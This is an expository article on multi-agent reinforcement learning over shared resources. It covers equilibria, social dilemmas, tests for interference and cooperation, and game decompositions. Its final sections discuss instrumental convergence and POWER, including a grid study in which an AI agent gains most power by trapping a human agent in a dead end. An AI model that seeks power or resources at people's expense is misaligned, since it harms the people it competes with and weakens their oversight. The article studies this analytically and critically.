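# Learning Agents That Share Limited Resources: Interference, Cooperation and Shared Power Budgets

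## Learning agents, their limits and the resources they share

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each with its own objective. These programs often draw on the same limited resource, such as electricity, radio channels, processor time or fish in a simulated lake, so one program's success can leave another worse off.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case of this kind, set in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing reservation systems each try to get as many confirmed seats as possible for their own users, and they learn to make phantom bookings. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to demand that is partly fake. The evening ends with empty tables in fully booked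 restaurants and hundreds of people who cannot dine, although every system did well by its own measure. The tables are a shared resource because several agents draw on them and one agent's use leaves less for the others.

### Reward, policy and return

At each time step a learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. For a reservation system the state might be the list of free tables, the actions might be to book, hold or release one, and the reward might be a point per confirmed seat. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

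r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 1.25 to the return if γ is 0.5 and 7.29 if γ is 0.9. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after each step. Their example is a Mars rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after every move, so γ is 0.95. They stress that γ is part of the agent's objective and should not be tuned to make learning work better.

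With one agent and fixed rules, this is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. If the process has finitely many states and actions, some policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning.

### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this to several agents. It has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once, and their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ, which also depends on the joint action. Other agents therefore affect both the reward agent i receives now and the state it faces next. For example, if a rival books the table a reservation system was about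 to confirm, the system loses that booking and has fewer tables to choose from next.

"The best policy" now has no meaning until somebody specifies what the others do. Given the others' policies, a best response is any policy that gives agent i its highest expected return. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, the condition is

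Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

We can check whether a set of policies is an equilibrium by holding all but one fixed, looking for a better policy for the remaining agent, and repeating this for each agent. An equilibrium need not be good for any agent, and a game can have several equilibria with very different rewards.

The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two agents either cooperates (C) or defects (D). For a shared supply, read C as taking a modest share and D as grabbing all one can. The row agent's payoff comes first:

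| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives an agent 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. This is the only equilibrium when the agents meet once, but repeated play can have others. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. With discount factor γ, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so a high γ does not guarantee cooperation.

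Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a general test for games of this type. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R (reward), for mutual defection P (punishment), for cooperating with a defector S (sucker) and for defecting against a cooperator T (temptation). The game is a social dilemma when

- R > P, so both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
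- R > S, so an agent prefers mutual cooperation to being the only cooperator;
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Two other well-known games pass the test with only one of the two motives:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
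| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

The right remedy depends on which motive is at work. In Stag Hunt, an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too, so credible assurance is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, assurance changes nothing, because the payoff from defecting is 1 higher whatever the partner does. In Chicken, assurance can backfire, because an agent does best to cooperate if it expects its partner to defect (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), but to defect if it is sure its partner will cooperate (4 rather than 3).

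### Independent learning and the moving target

So far the agents have known the game. A learner usually does not, and the simplest way to train several of them is to let each one learn as though it were alone. This is independent learning: every agent improves its own policy from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other learners as part of its environment. In the version built on Q-learning, a common algorithm, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) of the return from taking action aᵢ in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

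Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)]

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over agent i's next actions a′. No other agent's action appears anywhere in the rule. The others are still present, though, inside the probabilities that agent i experiences:

Prᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

The sum runs over all the actions the other agents might take. Its first factor, the environment's dynamics, stays fixed, but its second, the other agents' policies, changes as they learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* notes that an agent's expected return can therefore change even when its own policy and the objective environment do not.

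The matrix games show how much this can matter. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3q and defecting earns 1 + 3q. Both figures fall as the other agent learns to defect, but defecting always earns 1 more, so the right action never changes. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better at q = 0.6 (2.4 to 2.2) and defecting is better at q = 0.4 (1.8 to 1.6). A learner that has correctly worked out what to do can be wrong a little later, only because its partner has also been learning. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity when the other agents' changes are responses to the learner's own policy. The term excludes changes in the weather, which also make an environment unstable but do not respond to anyone's bookings.

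The usual proofs that a single learner will settle on a good policy assume a stable environment, so they no longer apply. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent learners still scale well and often achieve good results without these guarantees. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent learners with a central learner that chose both agents' actions. The agents had to collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid, and one item needed both agents at once. Over 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster because each explored 6 actions per state, while the central learner explored 36 combinations. Both methods reached the same optimal 13-step solution. But the harder item rewards both agents, so their interests barely conflict and the result is weak evidence about agents competing for a scarce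 supply.

Albrecht and colleagues report a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised form of independent Q-learning. In games where interests conflict, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners could behave chaotically and never settle, yet still average more than the equilibrium payoff. A game's equilibrium therefore does not necessarily predict what learners will do in it.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, show that no independent method can compute accurate coarse correlated equilibria in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the game. This is a weaker target than Nash equilibrium, because it allows the agents' play to be correlated and requires only that no agent would gain by committing in advance to some other policy. Their proof relies on an unproven but standard type of assumption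 about the difficulty of equilibrium problems.

With their own algorithm, the number of episodes needed rises steeply with the length of the game. In games that last H steps, the guaranteed error after n episodes shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/(3H+1)), provided each agent learns the exact value of all its actions after every episode. Halving the error bound then takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H is 1, and about 1,290 times as many when H is 10. Discounting helps, because distant steps count for so little that the algorithm can leave them out. These guarantees cover the worst case over all possible games, and a particular fishery or power grid may be much easier.

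### Four ways in which an agent can be bounded

People call an agent "bounded" for at least four reasons, and these affect its neighbours differently. Suppose three electric cars charge in one garage, each controlled by its own learning program.

A program may be short of computation or memory. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained to gather apples in a simulated world ran on small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and discarded old experience as new experience came in. They also did not reason about how the other agent was learning, which Leibo and colleagues describe as "a particular kind of bounded rationality". Limits like these make a charging program less competent without reducing the power it tries to take. If it cannot predict its neighbours, it may draw current at the worst moment for everybody, itself included.

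Another program may have a short horizon, which the discount factor γ measures. Say it earns 10 for charging now, or 12 for waiting one step until electricity is cheaper. With γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth 9.6, so the program charges now. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 10.8, so the program waits. More computation would not change either decision.

An agent's reward may also stop rising once it has enough of a resource. If a car needs 30 kilowatt-hours for tomorrow's trip and its program earns nothing for any charge beyond that, the program has no reason to take more. A program that resells charge at a profit has no such limit on its reward.

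Finally, an agent may have a limit on how much it can use. A fuse might stop one car from drawing more than 7 kilowatts, even if its program would do better with 11. This limit is a private budget because it stays the same whatever the other cars do. Under a shared cap on the whole garage, how much one car may draw depends on how much the others draw.

An agent may use little of a resource because it needs only a little or because a limit stops it from using more, and the two cases are easy to confuse from outside. Raising the limit distinguishes them. If two charging cars are given bigger fuses, the one that already has enough charge draws the same power as before, while the one that was limited by its fuse immediately draws more.

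### Flows, stocks and regrowth

Resources also differ in how much one agent's use limits another's. Any number of programs can read the same published map without using it up, so they don't compete for it. A kilowatt-hour stored in one car's battery, however, is unavailable to the next car. Radio spectrum falls in between, because transmitting doesn't use it up but simultaneous transmissions on one channel can interfere with each other.

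A flow is a resource that arrives at some rate and is lost if nobody uses it at the time. The electricity that the garage's connection can deliver is a flow, and so is a restaurant table at eight o'clock, which is why a phantom booking wastes the table. A stock, like the charge in a battery or the fish in a lake, stays until somebody takes from it. Leaving some of a flow unused helps only the agents who can use it right then, while leaving some of a stock also helps whoever comes later, possibly including the agent that held back.

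In a Markov game, a stock has to be part of the state, because what the agents take now changes how much is available later. A pure flow can affect the agents through their rewards alone. If nothing else carries over from one step to the next, agents sharing a flow play the same matrix game repeatedly.

Stocks also differ in whether and how they regrow. Ore in the ground does not regrow, while a storage battery is refilled from outside, at a rate that need not depend on how empty it is. A fish population grows from the fish that remain, so a heavy catch reduces later supply by removing both the fish caught and the offspring they would have had. This is the type of stock that agents can permanently ruin unintentionally.

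### Two meanings of "power"

Electrical power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a car that charges at 7 kilowatts for two hours uses 14 kilowatt-hours. An electrical power budget therefore limits how fast energy can be used at any moment, while an energy budget limits the total used over a period.

Power can also mean the ability to achieve goals. POWER, in capitals, is a formal measure of that ability, averaged over many possible goals. It is different from electrical power, and either can increase without the other. For example, a car that blocks the only free charger without drawing current gains ability by reducing its neighbours' ability, while a heater left on in an empty room draws two kilowatts without making anyone better able to achieve their goals.

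## What counts as interference and what counts as cooperation

Two agents that draw on the same supply can lower each other's returns, raise them or leave them as they were, whatever either agent intends. It makes sense, then, to define interference and cooperation by their effects. Agent i's attainable return is what its best response to its neighbour j's policy πⱼ earns:

Vᵢ(πⱼ) = max Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ)

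where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return, as before. Agent j interferes with agent i when j's pursuit of its own goal makes Vᵢ lower than it would otherwise be. A fall in i's current return is not enough. Suppose a reservation system is about to book one of two equally good tables and a rival takes it. The system misses that booking, but it can book the other table, so its attainable return is the same as before. With only one table, its attainable return would have fallen.

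Interference and cooperation have to be measured against a baseline. *CM3* (2018), which presents a method for training agents that have separate goals but should all succeed, defines an agent's greedy policy as the one that would be optimal if no other agent were present. This definition gives two baselines. An agent's solo return is what it earns by following its greedy policy when it is alone. Its disregard return is what it earns when all the agents are present and all follow their greedy policies, as when every car in traffic drives straight at its destination. Interference lowers the return an agent can attain below its solo return. Cooperation is behavior that raises the agents' returns above their disregard returns.

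An agent's solo return can be higher or lower than its return alongside other agents. A car could easily reach its destination on an empty road, but an agent in a team game may be unable to score without a partner.

### The cross-derivative test

For small changes in behavior, a derivative can replace the baseline. Let θⱼ be a number that sets agent j's policy, such as the probability that j cooperates. Then ∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ is the change in agent i's return per unit change in θⱼ, with i's own policy fixed. If i is already playing its only best response, the derivative is also the rate of change of its attainable return.

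A negative sign means that raising θⱼ hurts agent i, but it leaves open whether j has any reason to raise it. Multiplying by j's own derivative settles that:

Cⱼᵢ = (∂Uⱼ/∂θⱼ) · (∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ)

If Cⱼᵢ is negative, agent j hurts i by moving in the direction that benefits j, which is interference. If it is positive, moving in that direction also helps i. For a policy with many parameters, the product becomes the dot product of the two gradients.

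In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let i cooperate with probability p and j with probability q. The payoffs are Uᵢ = 1 + 3q − p and Uⱼ = 1 + 3p − q. Each unit increase in q lowers Uⱼ by 1 and raises Uᵢ by 3, so Cⱼᵢ = (−1)(3) = −3 for all p and q. Agent j therefore gains by lowering q, which hurts i. In Stag Hunt, Uᵢ = 1 − p + 2q + 2pq and Cⱼᵢ = (2p − 1)(2 + 2p), so the sign depends on p even though the game and the goals stay the same. Agent j's self-interest hurts i at p = 0.4, where Cⱼᵢ = −0.56, and helps i at p = 0.6, where Cⱼᵢ = 0.64.

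*CM3* contains a version of the test for discrete actions, where derivatives are unavailable. During training, a network learns to estimate the return towards agent i's goal if agent j takes a particular action now. If the estimate is the same for all of j's actions, j has no influence on i at that moment. The method learned faster than two of its three rivals on every task, including simulated lane changes and a game of Checkers, and beat the third in four of five environments. The estimates were one of three new components, and removing any of them hurt performance, so these results don't show how much the estimates contributed by themselves.

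### Changing the supply, changing the goals

Suppose two agents each need 4 units of a resource and have no use for more. If agent j first takes xⱼ units from a supply of S, agent i can get min(4, S − xⱼ). With a supply of 10, agent i can get 4 units for any xⱼ from 0 to 4, so the cross-derivative is zero. With a supply of 6, agent i can still get 4 if j takes 2 or less, but each further unit j takes leaves i with one less, down to 2 when j takes 4. The goals are the same in both cases, so whether they are compatible depends on the supply, which here must be at least 8.

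The derivative can miss an abrupt loss. If agent i needs all 4 units for a journey and gains nothing from fewer, its return drops to zero as soon as xⱼ passes 2, but the derivative is zero on either side of that point. In such cases one has to compare whole policies.

When an agent has several objectives, a neighbour may affect each one differently. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, consider traffic signals at two adjacent intersections. Each controller balances throughput against fairness between its queues, and cars that leave one intersection join the queues at the other. Whether one controller can raise throughput without reducing fairness depends on its neighbour's signal plan, so one cannot work out each controller's efficient policies separately and then combine them.

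An experiment with the Atari game Pong changed the goals and kept the environment the same. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of the two paddles its own Q-learning network, which received only the screen images and its own reward. A player that missed the ball always got −1. The player that scored got a reward ρ, which the researchers set at nine values from 1 to −1. At ρ = 1 the rewards sum to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. At ρ = −1 both players lose equally whenever the ball goes out, so their interests coincide. After 50 training epochs of 250,000 steps each, ten games per setting gave these averages:

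| Reward for scoring, ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

With ρ at −1, the players sometimes moved to the upper edge of the screen and hit the ball back and forth horizontally. This protected them from their own random moves, which at the edge could push a paddle in only one direction. They also stopped serving, because playing could only bring them losses, and waited about 400 frames for a random action to restart the game.

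The change was not gradual. Players with nothing to gain from scoring (ρ = 0) had the shortest rallies in the table, so removing the rivalry did not by itself produce cooperation. Full rivals hit the ball more often per point than players at ρ = −0.5, because skilled opponents return each other's shots, so rally length alone would have ranked the rivals as more cooperative. The long rallies at the bottom of the table varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543 hits at ρ = −1, because the players kept the ball in play indefinitely only in some exchanges.

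### Plans that conflict and plans that help

By the 1990s, researchers in automated planning classified relations between agents' plans as negative or positive. A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent has worked out in advance. The relation between two plans is negative if one obstructs the other, and positive if one makes the other easier to carry out or means it needs fewer resources.

De Weerdt's *Resource logic for plan merging* gives two causes of negative relations between plans. Both plans may need the same resource, or the order of their actions may lead to deadlock. Suppose two robots each need a drill and a clamp, and the workshop has one of each. If one robot picks up the drill and the other picks up the clamp, both wait forever because of the order in which they took the tools, even though one drill and one clamp would have been enough if the robots had taken turns.

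Agents can also cooperate by exchanging resources and goals to reduce the work each has to do. Say two vans from different companies start at the same depot, and each has one parcel for a town 10 km north and one for a town 10 km south. Each van drives 40 km. If they swap parcels so that one van goes north and the other south, each drives 20 km, and both companies benefit even if neither cares about the other's customers.

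These relations hold between subgoals, so they can differ from the relation between the agents' terminal goals. Two robots with perfectly compatible purposes may still block each other over a drill. The older approach also needs explicit plans that somebody can inspect and merge. A reinforcement learner usually has only a policy, which is why the effect on returns is the more general test. (Correlations in POWER extend the comparison to many possible goals at once.)

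### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

Most games mix common interest with conflict, and game theorists have tried to separate the two. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove that every finite game is the sum of three parts, which are unique:

- In the potential part, one function φ tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever a single agent changes its action, its gain equals the change in φ, as if all agents were trying to increase the same quantity.
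- In the harmonic part, incentives run in circles. If one driver wants to avoid another, who wants to follow, then each move by one gives the other a reason to move, and this never ends.
- In the nonstrategic part, an agent's payoff depends only on what the others do. It gives the agent no reason to prefer one of its own actions.

The split is easy to calculate for a game with two agents and two actions each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 3 for cooperating or 4 for defecting, an average of 3.5. If the other agent defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, an average of 0.5. These averages are the nonstrategic part. Subtracting them from the payoffs leaves −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting, whatever the other agent does.

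To find the harmonic part, go once around the four outcomes, changing one agent's action at a time, and add up the gains of whichever agent moves. From mutual cooperation, the row agent defects (+1), the column agent defects (+1), the row agent returns to cooperating (−1) and so does the column agent (−1). The sum is 0, so the harmonic part is zero:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Potential part | Harmonic part | Nonstrategic part |
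|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| C, D | 0, 4 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| D, C | 4, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 3.5, 0.5 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Interference can lie entirely outside the harmonic part of a game. The standard example of a social dilemma has no harmonic part, and the loss of 3 that each agent inflicts by defecting is all in the nonstrategic part. Suppose we swap the nonstrategic payoffs, so that this part gives an agent 0.5 when the other cooperates and 3.5 when the other defects. Each agent still gains 1 by defecting, but mutual defection now pays 4 each and mutual cooperation pays 0. The incentives and the equilibrium are unchanged, but defecting now helps the other agent instead of harming it. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the nonstrategic part of any game can make its pure equilibria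 coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

A nonzero harmonic part doesn't guarantee opposed interests either. Suppose two agents each choose one of two radio channels, and sharing a channel lowers one agent's payoff by 3 and the other's by 1. Both prefer separate channels. But if they start on the same channel and take turns switching until they have gone through all four outcomes and returned to the start, the payoff changes of the agent switching at each step sum to 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4, so the harmonic part is not zero. Multiplying the second agent's payoffs by three makes it zero without changing that agent's preferences.

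An older, simpler split for two agents gives both the average of their payoffs as the common-interest part and assigns half the difference, with opposite signs, to the conflict part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperation to defection lowers the common-interest part by 1 and raises the agent's share of the conflict part by 2. The net gain of 1 describes the dilemma well. Candogan and colleagues prefer their own split because nonstrategic payoffs, which have no effect on equilibria, can change the older one. That is a good reason to use their split for predicting behaviour, but it makes the split less suited to finding out who harms whom, since the harm may lie in those payoffs.

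Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposition of games*, raise a different objection to the three-part split. Adding a redundant action leaves a game strategically the same, but the construction doesn't relate the split of the enlarged game to the split of the original.

### Interference in learning

The moving target that independent learners face is a separate problem, because one agent can make another's learned policy stop working without taking anything from it. Suppose two programs exchange data and can use either of two equally good formats. If one switches format, the other's return falls until it learns the new format, and then it does as well as before. This is interference in learning, which lasts as long as the relearning takes, but not interference over a resource as defined above, because the return the second program could attain never changed.

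Interference over a resource concerns the first derivative ∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ, the effect of agent j's policy on agent i's return. Interference in learning concerns the second derivative ∂²Uᵢ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, the effect of j's policy on the direction in which i should adjust its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the first derivative is 3 and the second is 0, so each agent can greatly harm the other without changing what the other should do. In Stag Hunt the second derivative is 2, so the better action changes as the partner learns.

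Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, collect these second derivatives for all agents in one matrix and split it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the matrix is purely symmetric, the game is a potential game, and learners that follow their gradients settle. If it is purely antisymmetric, they call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations that describe frictionless motion in physics. In their example, one agent chooses x to minimise xy while the other chooses y to minimise −xy. With infinitely small steps, the learners circle the only equilibrium, x = y = 0, at a constant distance. With a step size of 0.1, x² + y² grows by 1% at every update, so they slowly spiral away.

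In continuous games, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts correspond only roughly to the potential and harmonic parts of finite games. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that the decomposition of finite games doesn't extend straightforwardly to continuous ones.

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure the weight of a game's potential part on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring nonstrategic payoffs. When they ran a standard learning algorithm on randomly generated games, the learners rarely reached an equilibrium in games scoring below 0.4 and mostly did in games scoring above 0.6. The average score fell as they added agents or actions, which suggests that large groups are harder to stabilise, although real resource problems have more structure than random payoffs. Matching Pennies, in which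 one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, scores 0.00. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 1.00, and its learners reliably settle on mutual defection. A high score therefore predicts that learning will settle, but it doesn't measure how good the outcome is for the agents.

### Hard cases

Agents can cooperate without goodwill, just by avoiding each other. Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor, and a robot earns 10 per trip when it has the corridor to itself. If both drive as though they were alone, they collide and earn 0. If both keep right, they lose a little time and each earns 9. Keeping right counts as cooperation because it raises both returns from 0 to 9. Each robot still earns 1 less than it would alone, so agents can cooperate and still interfere with each other.

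Avoidance can also hurt a bystander. In a game from Candogan and colleagues with three drivers and two roads, the first driver wants to avoid the second, and the second wants to follow the first. The third driver loses 2 for each other driver on its road. While the first two share a road, the third takes the other road and loses nothing. When the first driver escapes, each road has one of them on it, so the third loses 2 whichever road it takes. The first driver interferes with the third even though the first driver's payoff doesn't depend on the third.

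In the game of Chicken above, suppose a strong agent always grabs and a weak one always gives way because it is weak. The strong agent gets 4 and the weak one gets 1, while both would get 0 if neither gave way. The weak agent's conduct is therefore cooperative in its effect. The strong agent's conduct is interference, since the weak agent could attain 4 if the strong one yielded and can attain only 1 because it doesn't. Interference and cooperation therefore have to be tested separately in each direction, and an outcome without conflict can still be very unequal. If the weak agent stops yielding once it gains strength, its earlier restraint came from its weakness.

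Turn-taking can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose two cars share a charger, each needs it every second night, and by chance they started on different nights. Each would do just as well if its program ignored the other, so the cars are compatible but not cooperating. Now suppose they started on the same night, and each program learned from its own rewards to stay away when the charger was likely to be busy, until the two cars alternated. Nobody intended this either, but it counts as cooperation because each program now responds to the other and both gain by it. Delaying one car by a night would distinguish the two cases, because the other car would come as usual in the first and eventually adjust in the second.

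Members of a cartel cooperate with each other and interfere with outsiders. If two cars coordinate so that the charger is never free for a third, each of the two might gain 2 while the third loses 5, which reduces social welfare by 1. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high interfere with buyers in the same way. Anyone who claims that agents cooperate should therefore name the agents who gain and count the returns of those left out.

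## Whether agents with unrelated goals compete for the same means

Suppose two of the charging cars have unrelated goals. One has to reach the airport tomorrow, and the other has to deliver flowers across town. These trips are the cars' terminal goals, which they pursue for their own sake. Charging is an instrumental subgoal, which each car pursues only as a means to its trip. If the garage can charge only one of them by morning, they compete for power even though neither car's goal involves the other.

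The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different terminal goals are easier to achieve with the same means, such as energy, money, computing time or room to move.
2. Those means are limited.
3. Agents with unrelated terminal goals therefore have conflicting instrumental subgoals.

The first premise is close to what Nick Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He argued that some things raise the chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

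Agents with unrelated goals don't necessarily compete for the same means. They compete over a resource only if together they want more of it than there is. If the resource is a flow, they also have to want it at the same time. And different goals can call for different means. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests the instrumental convergence thesis on language models, treats the thesis as conditional partly for this reason, citing an argument that agents with different goals may choose different intermediate strategies.

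### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the formula for POWER, the measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals. Start in a state s and draw a reward function R at random from some distribution D. Work out V*(s), the highest return the agent could get from s under that reward function. Then average over many draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

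E stands for the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of later rewards into a weighted average, so POWER stays on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that can never leave its current state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With n such states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1). Each extra option adds less than the one before it, with the second adding 0.17 and the tenth 0.009.

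A state's POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, being shut down has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by swapping rewards between states. If turning left leads to one final outcome and turning right leads to a choice of two, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. In four of them the 3 is on the right, so turning right is best for two-thirds of these goals. Their general theorem applies when the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another. For any distribution of goals, at least as many relabellings then give the first state more POWER as give the second more.

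The theorem supports the first premise, at least for agents that act optimally. But it concerns one agent in a fixed environment, so it can't show that one agent's gain is another's loss.

### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extend POWER to two agents, H and A, which move around a grid. H stands for a human and A for an AI that learns much faster. The procedure is:

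1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. Let H learn its best policy while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and let A learn its best policy against it.
4. Calculate each agent's return from every state, with both policies in place, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

H's POWER is then

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

and A's formula is the same with the letters exchanged. Here V_H is the return that H's frozen policy earns against the trained A, which may be less than H could get by learning again. This order of learning also avoids a technical problem. If both agents had to be at a Nash equilibrium and the game had several, POWER would have no single value.

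They then compare two correlations, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward correlation measures how similar the agents' terminal goals are. The POWER correlation measures whether states that are good for one agent's prospects are also good for the other's.

The first two-agent grid had 3 by 3 cells, and the agents could pass through each other. With a reward correlation of 0, the POWER correlation was about −0.5. It reached zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2 and was necessarily 1 when the rewards were identical. The 0.2 figure depends on how the experimenters mixed the goals. They gave the agents identical reward functions with probability 0.2 and unrelated ones otherwise.

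H had less POWER when A stood in the centre, where A had more ways to move, but A's POWER hardly depended on where H stood. A correlation of −0.5 also means that differences in A's POWER account for only a quarter of the variation in H's.

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment in a maze of 31 cells, always with unrelated goals. They tried short-sighted agents, for which a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of its value, and far-sighted ones. They also tried forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell. The POWER correlations were:

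| Discount factor γ | Overlap allowed | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against overlap made the interests of short-sighted agents less opposed, because neither agent could move freely when they were side by side. Under the rule, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 when A was next to it in a corridor, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 when A was at a junction farther away. A's POWER was also low when they were adjacent, so both had a reason to keep apart.

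For far-sighted agents, the same rule made things worse. A had its highest POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from blocking the exit, and H's POWER was low in those same positions. This effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

### Why the grids are weak evidence

In these experiments, each agent had a separate random reward for every joint state, meaning every combination of the two agents' positions. When A moved, H therefore faced a completely different set of rewards, even if A was on the far side of the maze. The agents' goals were statistically unrelated, but each goal depended partly on where the other agent stood. Most goals that we'd call unrelated don't depend on each other's positions in this way. For example, a car going to the airport keeps the same destination when a van delivering flowers changes lanes.

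A much smaller example shows how far this can produce the result on its own. Let H and A each have two cells. Each agent is either free to choose its cell or stuck in one, and they move once, at the same time. Rewards and learning work as in the grids, with four joint positions. The average rewards are:

| Who can move | H's reward | A's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| Only H | 0.667 | 0.500 |
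| Only A | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If A is stuck, H chooses between two known rewards and gets 0.667 on average. If A can move, H can only pick the cell that is better on average over A's two positions, which gives 0.617. As in the grids, H does worse when A has more options, but A does equally well however many H has. The correlation across the four rows is −0.17, even though the agents have no resource to compete over here.

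If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, H would get 0.667 whenever it was free to move, and the correlation would be exactly 0. The POWER correlation across all 81 joint states of the 3-by-3 grid would also be 0, because agents that can pass through each other and whose rewards depend only on their own cells can't affect each other's returns.

In the small example, H also loses because it learns first. If H could learn again after A had settled on a policy, it would get 0.667, and if A had learned first, A would get 0.617 instead of H. This is interference in learning rather than over a resource, because H's attainable return never falls.

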